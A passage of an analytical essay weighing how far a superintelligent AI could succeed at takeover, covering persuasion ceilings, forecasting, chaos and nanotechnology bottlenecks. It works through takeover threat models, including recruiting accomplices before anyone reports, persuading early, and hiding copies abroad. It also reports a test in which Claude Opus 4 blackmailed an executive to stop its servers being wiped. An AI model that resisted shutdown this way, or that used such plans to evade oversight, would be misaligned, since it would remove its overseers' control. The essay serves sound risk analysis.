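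Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open argument. The covert effect may be small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. An AI with a goal of its own could bring the subject up more often, but someone would be more likely to notice.

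Results from real campaigns also suggest that attention is the bottleneck. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found hardly any signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the targets replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT have also failed to attract real audiences. AI persuasion is also far from free once the cost of reaching people is included. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

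### Few accomplices, many chances

An AI attempting a takeover might not need to shift average opinion, only to persuade one engineer to copy a file, a few technicians to build something, or an official to delay a shutdown by a day. The experiments provide little evidence about its chances, because most people who would agree with a policy or give away some of a £1 bonus would refuse to betray an employer or help make a weapon.

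But an AI can contact a great many people. Suppose it writes to 10 million and gets the same response rates as the campaign Tadepalli describes, using the lower figure for engagement. Then 170,000 people would reply and 17,000 would talk for an hour or more. If one in a thousand of those 17,000 would eventually do something seriously harmful for the AI, it would have 17 accomplices. That is fewer than two in every million people contacted, too few for an opinion poll to detect.

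The difficulty is that the other 16,983 have also talked to it. Suppose the AI makes its real request to one person at a time, and each has a 0.1% chance of agreeing and a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports is

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%.

The chance of finding five accomplices before the first report is about six in a million. If the AI chose its targets so well that agreement was nine times as likely as a report, it would have a 90% chance of finding one accomplice before the first report and a 59% chance of finding five. Choosing the right people therefore matters more than reaching many people. The AI could also hide the purpose of a request, leaving people nothing obvious to report. Even if someone did report it, a single report might do little harm to the plan while people still took such messages for ordinary scams.

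### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Persuasion may have a low ceiling because people already hold beliefs and have limited attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues see no obvious way for AI to remove either obstacle. People also hear from others. Each participant in the experiments faced one persuader with nobody arguing the other side, whereas a real engineer could ask colleagues, family or perhaps another AI for a second opinion.

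Distrust protects people from AI persuasion less reliably than one might expect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning shown before the conversation helped protect people against an AI that was trying to change their views. But *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI argues people out of conspiracy theories, found that the AI was not detectably less persuasive when participants knew in advance that it would try to persuade them. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants who believed they were talking to an AI were persuaded more, because they thought an AI could not change its mind and so argued back less. No participant in these studies thought the AI was trying to seize power. People who knew that would surely be far more guarded, which gives such an AI a reason to do its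 persuading before anyone suspects it.

Those who think persuasion has a high ceiling point to personal data, patience and trust. So far, studies have found little benefit from personal data. Simon reports that tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics added little in a study of more than 42,000 people, and Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither targeted messages nor interactive dialogue was much more persuasive than one generic message. But knowing someone's age and politics is very different from knowing their debts, secrets and whom they love. Tuxedage advises against playing the box game with friends, partly because friends know the gatekeeper well enough to tailor their arguments.

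Private information may be more useful for threats than for arguments, because a victim of blackmail can comply without agreeing with the AI. The Spectator describes a test in which researchers told the model Claude Opus 4 that they would wipe its servers that afternoon, and gave it access to planted emails suggesting that an executive was having an affair. Claude used the emails to blackmail him, promising to keep the affair confidential if he cancelled the wipe.

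Trust is harder to test because it takes so long to build. Hackenburg and colleagues paired strangers, and they note that the AI's advantage might not hold against persuaders whom people already know. But an assistant that has given someone good advice every day for a year is no longer a stranger. Some people have already acted on what a chatbot told them. The Spectator reports that an elderly man from New Jersey packed his bags to meet a chatbot called Big Sis Billie in New York, fell while hurrying for his train, and died. Such cases show only that some people are very vulnerable. The closest thing to a long-term test is Velez and colleagues' eight-week study, but their chatbot argued about one policy when it came up rather than spending the eight weeks winning someone's confidence.

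*Levels of superpersuasion* places the likely ceiling on AI persuasion at the level of a charismatic leader who can tailor the message to each follower or be in many places at once. That would be a great deal of power, though well short of the ability to take over any mind through a terminal. Charismatic leaders have raised armies without being able to talk privately with every soldier. But they usually did so by offering followers something they already wanted, and they often had to compete with rivals who offered something else.

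## Strategy and foresight: how much better planning can get

A leader who can raise an army still has to decide how to use it. That takes what Bostrom calls strategizing, which means setting distant goals, modelling opponents and adapting the plan to what they do. How far a superintelligence could outdo people at this depends on how much the best human planning can be improved.

Tic-tac-toe leaves no room for better planning, while chess leaves plenty. The research group AI Impacts argues in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead in pinball, and that greater intelligence would hardly change that. A takeover would probably involve tasks of all three kinds.

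### How much can a mind infer from little data?

The best-known case that there is a great deal of room for improvement is Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars start to flicker, one each second. After a month and a half, the flickers amount to about four million bits, which seem to form a picture. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By then, physicists have worked out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space and have a fairly good theory of how the objects move.

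The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. Humanity pretends to be stupid, persuades the aliens to give it access to their internet, reads their physics papers, and gets one of them to mix vials that arrived in the mail. The contents assemble themselves into microscopic machines. By then, three days have passed for the aliens since they began speaking to humanity, but humans have had half a billion years to plan. The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the aliens stand for us.

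Much of the story's force comes from that ratio, which makes the humans about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. With the same advantage over us, an AI would get roughly 500 million years of thinking in three days. At 10,000 times human speed, the minimum that MIRI imagines, it would get 82 years, which is still a formidable amount of time to prepare.

Yudkowsky also argues that people use very little of the information in what they see. He imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", a mind that weighs every hypothesis by the rules of probability, watching a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he writes, it would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. In theory, one bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits could pick out one hypothesis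 in a million. A webcam frame contains far more than twenty bits.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replies that hardly any of those bits are about gravity. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. For two theories A and B,

odds of A over B after the frames = odds before × (probability of the frames if A is true / probability of the frames if B is true).

Let A be general relativity and B a rule that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate. Both predict practically the same three frames, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds remain heavily in favour of the simpler rule, as they were at the start.

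A second apple would not help. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Since the apples visibly fall side by side rather than towards each other, titotal argues that the video even counts against the idea that masses attract. To keep that idea, the AI would have to suppose that an enormous mass was out of view, but it could also explain the same frames by supposing that the camera was in an accelerating spaceship.

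The argument fails because a large amount of data can contain little evidence. For example, a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains very little information about the room.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Einstein got to general relativity partly by thinking about how gravity resembles acceleration, so a very fast mind might well invent the theory while looking at an apple, though it would have no reason to believe it. titotal also concedes that a real AI would be far less constrained than one that had seen only a few frames, because it would have read the physics textbooks, just as the humans in the story read the aliens' papers.

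A takeover depends on many facts that are not in any textbook, such as where a submarine is. Some leave traces in shipping records or in the way people write, and a better mind would infer more from those traces than any human analyst. If a fact leaves no trace, the AI has to discover it, sometimes by physical experiment.

### What chaos puts out of reach

Even an AI that knew all the relevant laws could not predict everything, because some systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in its knowledge of them grow exponentially.

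Suppose that errors grow tenfold at each time step, and that a prediction is useless once it is off by a metre. Someone who knows the starting position to within a millimetre can predict three steps ahead. Measuring a thousand times better, to within a micrometre, extends this to six steps, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to nine. In general, the number of predictable steps is

log(largest tolerable error / initial error) / log(growth per step).

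Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this limits what any intelligence can foresee. Weather simulations are quite good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Better instruments and models extend this range slowly, and quantum mechanics makes perfect measurement impossible.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected path, it hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles the difference in angle. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, where L is the distance between disks and R is their radius.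 With these measurements the factor is 5. An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows in 12 bounces to

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm,

which is enough to make the ball miss a disk it should have hit in the centre. A player who knew the position only to a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. So measuring a million times more precisely buys fewer than nine extra bounces, and after that there is nothing left to buy.

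This rules out takeover stories like one that AI Impacts describes, in which a boxed AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice in your next conversation. That change sets off a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with deadly nanofactories. At least one link in such a chain will be chaotic, so nobody, including the AI, can predict what follows it and plan accordingly.

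Chaos may also limit manipulation. Neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts reports that errors in predicting them typically grow large in less than a second. An AI that wanted to persuade a guard might copy his brain and test thousands of sentences on the copy to find one that works, but the copy might soon stop behaving like the guard. It is unclear how much this matters, because Heninger and Johnson treat whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic as an unsolved question, and plenty of human behaviour is easy to predict without a brain scan. For example, a guard with large gambling debts is more likely than most to take a bribe.

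### Steering instead of predicting

Human pinball champions score highly even though they can't predict the ball any better than physics allows. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back, so that it rarely goes near the chaotic part of the table. A limit on prediction therefore need not limit the score. Someone who cared only about the score might also drag the ball with a magnet, or open the machine and change the number on the display.

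A planner can also correct errors as they appear. If an error of one millimetre grows tenfold at every step, it reaches a kilometre after six steps. But if the planner checks the system after each step and pushes it back to within a millimetre of its target, the error never exceeds a centimetre. Fusion engineers control hot plasma this way, with magnets that react very quickly, even though they could not predict where each bit of plasma would be a second later. Fast correction can make up for a lack of foresight, and an AI would be able to react very quickly.

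It can also choose plans that do not depend on a precise forecast. An AI that hides copies of itself in ten countries does not need to know which government will search its data centres first. Such plans use extra resources, but they require much less knowledge of the future than the story about the tone of voice.

Steering does require the AI to observe the system and intervene repeatedly. During the covert part of a takeover attempt, people might notice any of these interventions, so the AI has to choose between letting errors grow and risking exposure. Human opponents would also resist being steered, unlike the plasma in a reactor. They would make corrections of their own and might deliberately act at random to be harder to predict.

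Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, see the limits of foresight as grounds for more optimism. They argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction works, and less with long-term ones, where no one can do better than rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If so, a human leader with good AI advisers might hold out against a superintelligent strategist.

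AI Impacts considers this unlikely. Working out good rules of thumb is itself hard, and the Swedish data could mean that voters and company boards also want charisma.

Barak and Edelman are probably right that extra intelligence helps less over long horizons, but it still helps, and their data only compare people with other people.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting is the part of strategy that researchers have measured best. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large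 language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

By July 2026, AI systems had almost closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgment about one-off events.

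The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI is being compared with human performance at a fixed point in the past. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points to another weakness. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August clearly beat that price, so a system could do very well on these questions by copying it.

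Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a live contest in which bots and professional forecasters predict events that have not happened yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that earlier claims of parity, such as the one in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), mostly relied on questions whose answers were already known and can leak into what the AI reads. The live contest avoids this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against a team of professional forecasters, where 0 means a tie.

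| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave a 66% probability to the outcome that occurred when the professionals gave it 80%. With a score of −0.3, the bots' figure would be 79.8%. The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place on 20 August in a separate Metaculus tournament open to everyone. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

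Some people report much larger advantages. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to talk about it, so such stories are weak evidence of what a typical system can do.

AI could keep improving after it matches the best human forecasters, as chess programs did after they drew level with the best players in the 1990s. Forecasting may offer less room for improvement than chess, because no forecaster can remove real uncertainty. If an event has a true probability p, even a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p). If every question on a test had a true probability of 91%, the best possible average would be 0.082, and the superforecasters' score of 0.081 would already be about as good as possible.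 If better research could make every answer nearly certain, the best possible score would be close to zero. Nobody knows where real questions fall between these extremes, but AI systems that kept improving well past the human score would begin to show how much room there is.

A planner also has to forecast what will happen *if* it does something, which ordinary forecasting questions do not test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried such conditional questions about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on them. Experts he spoke to in November thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters at this.

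Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose an AI notices that hackers who stay quiet for a month after breaking into a network are seldom caught. Perhaps staying quiet protects them, or perhaps only skilled hackers have the patience to do it and their skill protects them. If it's the skill, an AI that waited but lacked it could be more likely to be caught than it expected. Alexander suggests that AIs might separate cause from coincidence by making forecasts for every combination of the relevant circumstances. Forecasting all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no circumstances would exhaust a human team but take an AI little effort.

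To find out how well this works, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times. This shows them the range of results the decision can lead to, whereas in the real world they would see only one.

### A plan without rehearsal

AI's famous victories in strategy games came after a lot of practice. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Meta's Cicero learned from tens of thousands of human games of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. In 2022 it placed in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in an online league. Each program could lose as often as necessary while it learned. An AI planning a takeover has no past takeovers to study, and it may not survive a failed attempt.

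A superintelligent AI could practise many parts of a takeover plan through ordinary work, and it could learn how governments behave under pressure from past coups, wars and pandemics. But it could not practise the whole plan against a world that has realised what is going on. People who would never normally cooperate might then do so, and officials might shut down networks that no one has ever shut down.

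Simulation would fill only part of this gap. An AI could rehearse its plan a million times, with copies of itself playing the generals, engineers and ministers. But the copies would share its mistakes. If it wrongly believed that operators ignore a certain alarm, the simulated operators would ignore it too, and the simulations would not reveal the error.

The AI would also have to predict how fast other AIs improve, because one of them might be able to stop it. Forecasters have an unusually bad record of predicting AI progress. One failure Alexander lists is from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year.

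The handicap depends on how much the plan relies on details the AI has had to guess. In 1945, the United States tested its complicated plutonium bomb in the desert before using one in war, but it dropped the much simpler uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first exploding one, because its engineers understood the design well enough to trust it.

Suppose an AI's plan works 95% of the time if its picture of the world is right, but only 30% of the time if the picture is wrong in some important way. If there is a 20% chance that the picture is wrong, the plan's overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 82%. A plan that works just as well when the picture is right, and 70% of the time when it is wrong, raises this to 90%. A very able planner would look for plans that still work when its picture is wrong, and would know better than most people which of its beliefs were guesses. But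 it could not eliminate the 20% chance of being wrong by thinking harder about the same information.

The defenders would be improvising as well. No government has fought a superintelligence, and many of the people who would make decisions in the first hours have probably never considered the possibility. Governments could hold exercises to prepare, but an AI with access to their networks might learn as much from the exercises as they did.

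## Technology research and hacking: can thought alone produce decisive power?

Technology research matters so much to Yudkowsky and Soares because an AI with a weapon its opponents had never imagined might not need to outwit them, as it would with ordinary weapons. Hacking could give an AI some of the same power more quickly, by giving it control of computers, money and machines that already exist. Both research and hacking start as pure thought, which an AI can do quickly and in secret. But inventions still have to be built, and an AI could use a software flaw only until somebody fixed it.

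### What biology proves

Yudkowsky and Soares' main example of a decisive invention is nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the world is already full of microscopic factories that copy themselves, though many people find the idea absurd. Algae about a thousandth of a millimetre wide run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and assemble whatever protein the instructions describe. One such protein, kinesin, walks along fibres inside nerve cells, pulling cargo at up to 200 steps a second. Cells also make non-protein materials, such as bone, by first making proteins that put the other ingredients in place.

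Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that much better machines are possible, because evolution has explored very few designs. A useful mutation takes a long time to spread. If it raises reproductive success by a fraction s, it needs roughly

2 ln(N) / s

generations to spread through a population of N. For a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. Changes that help only in combination are harder still. If a design needs five genes and each is present in 10% of the population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five. The nerve between a giraffe's brain and its throat shows the result. It runs down the whole neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, about fifteen feet in all, because the same nerve took a direct route in fish and evolution never started again. An engineer could change all five parts at once.

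Evolution also builds with weak materials. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. In 1998 Rob Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel of diamond or corundum that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. A person with such cells could hold their breath for about four hours. Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes "mechanosynthesis", building things by moving atoms directly into position. By Drexler's estimates, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider conservative, tiny factories that work this way could double in number every hour, so one would become about 17 million in a day. An AI that got this technology a few months before anyone else could plausibly destroy all its competitors.

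This is a strong argument that such machines are possible, but a much weaker one that they are easy to build. Birds proved that flight was possible, but people still spent centuries failing to fly. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit in a cube of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a triumph of prediction, which in a way it is, but by their own figures, after more than sixty years of work by one of the richest industries on Earth, today's best memory cards are still about 6,000 times less dense than he showed to be possible. Their storage element is almost five times as wide as Feynman's cube and holds one fifty-seventh as much.

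They accept that the first AIs smarter than humans may be unable to build a machine even if it is physically possible. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could build one, because they think the work is mostly thinking and the testing would not take long.

### Trying to build with diamond

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes an attempt to build some of this technology. Its title comes from Yudkowsky's phrase for the machines an AI might use to kill everyone. In chemistry, diamondoids are hydrocarbons whose carbon atoms form strong cages, as in diamond. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project to build a "nanofactory" out of such materials. They expected to assemble complex structures in bulk by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single pair of carbon atoms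 on a diamond surface.

The first step was supposed to be placing one pair of carbon atoms. A tool would pick them up, press them onto the diamond and let go. But a tool can't grip anything by friction at that scale, so it has to bond to the atoms. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away, which may well pull the brick off too. In computer simulations, pulling the carbon back off the surface took less energy than leaving it there, and in one set of runs the better of two tools failed four times out of five. Two tools that touched could also fuse together or tear hydrogen atoms off each other. A later paper reported that the better tool worked every time. titotal doubts this, though one of his readers suggested a physical reason why it might be true.

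Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team, which gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are so hard to image at the atomic level that the team could not have told whether a placement had worked, so the calculations about the best tool for diamond were useless for building anything. The team switched to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch.

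titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all, and probably won't be diamondoid. He is more hopeful about machines made from DNA, since evolution has already solved many of the problems. *Grey goo is unlikely* adds further physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of keeping one part of a microscopic machine much hotter than the rest. It also points out that a self-copying machine can grow only as fast as it finds its scarcest ingredient. Algae and bacteria often run short of iron. Designs that use only the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air would avoid that shortage, but they are the designs furthest from anything people can make.

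It is debatable how much this tells us about a superintelligence. One reader complained that titotal's post hardly deals with AI, and the post does cover only roughly the next decade and assume no intelligence explosion. The failure of one small, underfunded team is weak evidence of what a far better mind could do, but stronger evidence of the kind of obstacle it would meet. Nobody discovered the imaging problem through better calculations, and it is not obvious that anyone could have.

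Other readers replied that an AI would not need diamond, because engineered bacteria might work instead. That could be true, but one of them pointed out that having to change the mechanism should lower confidence in the conclusion. If Alice says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, and an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the ship may still sink by hitting a sandbar, but Alice should be a little less sure that it will sink. How much less depends on how many other routes there are. If nanotechnology has a 50% chance of giving an AI victory, and everything else together has an independent 90% chance, the AI wins 95% of the time, and ruling out nanotechnology lowers this only to 90%.

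Yudkowsky and Soares say that their book's argument does not depend on nanotechnology, and their story is consistent with this. In the story, an AI named Sable develops nanotechnology only about three years after its training, when a pandemic has already crippled humanity and robots have taken over the jobs of people who died.

### The experiment bottleneck

The disagreement comes down to how much of invention is thinking. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

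1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a project is 80% thinking and 20% physical testing, making the thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project about 3.6 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would be only five times as fast. A five-year project would still take a year, all of it spent waiting for test results.

Like MIRI in its comparison with grocery shopping, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reasoning in another part of the book's supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* But they deny that the share taken up by testing is fixed, because a good thinker would work on whatever was slowing it down.

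One way to do this is to get more out of existing data. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, before astronomers tested it on new observations during the 1919 solar eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need the eclipse. This approach works when somebody has already collected the decisive data, as astronomers had for Mercury. It would not have helped Moriarty's team much, because there were hardly any images of the surface to reinterpret.

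An AI could also replace physical tests with simulations. Some robots already learn to move this way. titotal is less optimistic about chemistry, where the exact equations are too hard to solve and good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One reader replied that an AI that could stay hidden could wait weeks or even months. Slow simulations may therefore only delay an AI, and the delay matters mainly if somebody might discover it or another AI might overtake it in the meantime.

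Parallel testing could replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If each quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority of fifteen independent tests is right 95% of the time. But the tests have to be independent. If the same contaminated sample goes into all fifteen, they may all be wrong together, and titotal remarks that no AI can yet work out that "your idiot labmate Bob" has been contaminating the samples. Parallel tests also take more equipment, more orders and more people, which is a serious problem for an AI trying to hide what it is building, though not for one working openly for a drug company.

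The most ambitious reply is that an AI would build faster laboratories first. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen and mapped most of the genome in the last two, with better methods and machines. The example shows how much good tools can speed up research, but the project took eleven years to reach that speed. An AI would likewise have to get the parts for its first fast laboratory from ordinary suppliers and rely on people to deliver and install them.

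Finally, an AI might skip a test by preparing for every likely result. Engineers built the first GPS satellites with two clock settings, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. An AI could similarly design a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. This would protect it against uncertainties it knows about, but not against problems like Moriarty's, which the theorists had not considered.

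If these replies are all correct, testing could take much less time. The table applies Amdahl's law to titotal's guess of 60 years, assuming that testing is 20% of the work and thinking takes no time.

| Speed of physical testing | Time to build a nanofactory |
|---|---|
| As now | 12 years |
| 10 times faster | 14 months |
| 100 times faster | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 times faster | 4 days |

In the Sable story, the AI develops its first molecular factories in about a week. Matching that would require testing to be over 600 times faster than it is now. Such a speedup is more plausible for an AI that already runs the world's laboratories than for one secretly renting a few. The 80/20 split is only an illustration, and titotal would surely put the testing share higher. If half the work were testing, all the durations in the table would be two and a half times as long.

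### Estimating one technology at a time

Nobody has a good estimate of the real split for nanotechnology or any other technology that an AI might use in a takeover. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular inventions are. Cotra, for example, expects a civilisation of superhuman AIs to develop, within a year or two, molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it can do all AI research, but is less sure that enough brilliant workers are all it takes to produce such technologies.

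Epoch AI proposes estimating how long AIs would need to develop each technology. A researcher would first define the technology precisely and specify the AIs' abilities, number, speed and physical equipment. The only public example Epoch AI can think of is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

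Epoch AI argues that a lower bound on what a superintelligence could invent would be useful even if nobody can predict its actual inventions. If a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, anyone who expects smarter ones to do it would have to explain how the extra intelligence would help.

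Engineers have sometimes managed this kind of forecast. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it selected successful forecasts. Both men also showed that something was possible without showing when it would arrive.

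For a takeover, the assumption about equipment may matter most. A billion AIs with a robotic industry could develop new technology much more easily than a billion AIs with a few hired technicians who must not find out what they are making. A takeover attempt would begin in conditions closer to the second case, so an estimate that assumed the first would make the attempt look much easier than it is.

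### Where AI has already made discoveries

Mathematics requires almost no physical testing, so Amdahl's rule does not tightly limit what fast thinking can achieve there. AI made major progress in the field in 2026. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved on a related result. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and, like the Riemann hypothesis, is a Millennium Problem. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, called the solution an "incredible accomplishment". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that in October AI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts worked through the proof.

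On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof, which he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. There was no version for people to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein began a guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its second draft was 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

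OpenAI's achievement in October was broader. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says the manuscripts fall into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that most results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. Mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the collection "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

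These results are strong evidence that AI can make discoveries that the best human thinkers have failed to make, and that its methods can be too long for people to follow. But fast thinking is unusually effective in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof perfectly and a failed attempt uses only computing time. OpenAI's model could therefore fail on nine problems in ten and still produce hundreds of results. An AI designing a weapon would have no equivalent of Lean for checking that the weapon worked.

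Biology is a better test, because a design has to work in a test tube. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News (2026), which is impressive for work that used to need specialised models from start to finish. An AI with access to a laboratory could make up for the failures by testing many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, 26 designs give a 95% chance that at least one will. Without a laboratory, the AI's first design would have to work. A machine with five new parts, each with an independent 11% chance of working, would work about once in 62,000 tries. Binding to a target is also much simpler than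 walking along a fibre or self-replicating.

A design also needs somebody to make it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work depends partly on hand and eye skills learned through practice, which good written advice may not replace. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those that design proteins now, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. It also tested beginners, whereas an AI that could pay an experienced laboratory to do the work would not need to teach anyone.

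### Sable and the Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky and Soares' story opens with Sable, an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, Sable works on a set of mathematical problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips, doing as much thinking as a person could do in about fourteen thousand years. It solves some of the problems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis alone because a proof would attract too much attention.

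A real AI has now reached that mark, and no takeover has followed. The proof removes one reason to dismiss the story, because an AI with Sable's mathematical ability is no longer science fiction. But Sable can do it overnight and alone, whereas Torres reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. Sable also has a lasting memory and gets smarter as it runs on more chips. Great mathematicians do not usually make great generals, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who chose the Riemann hypothesis as a detail in a story, never claimed that any AI able to prove it could defeat humanity.

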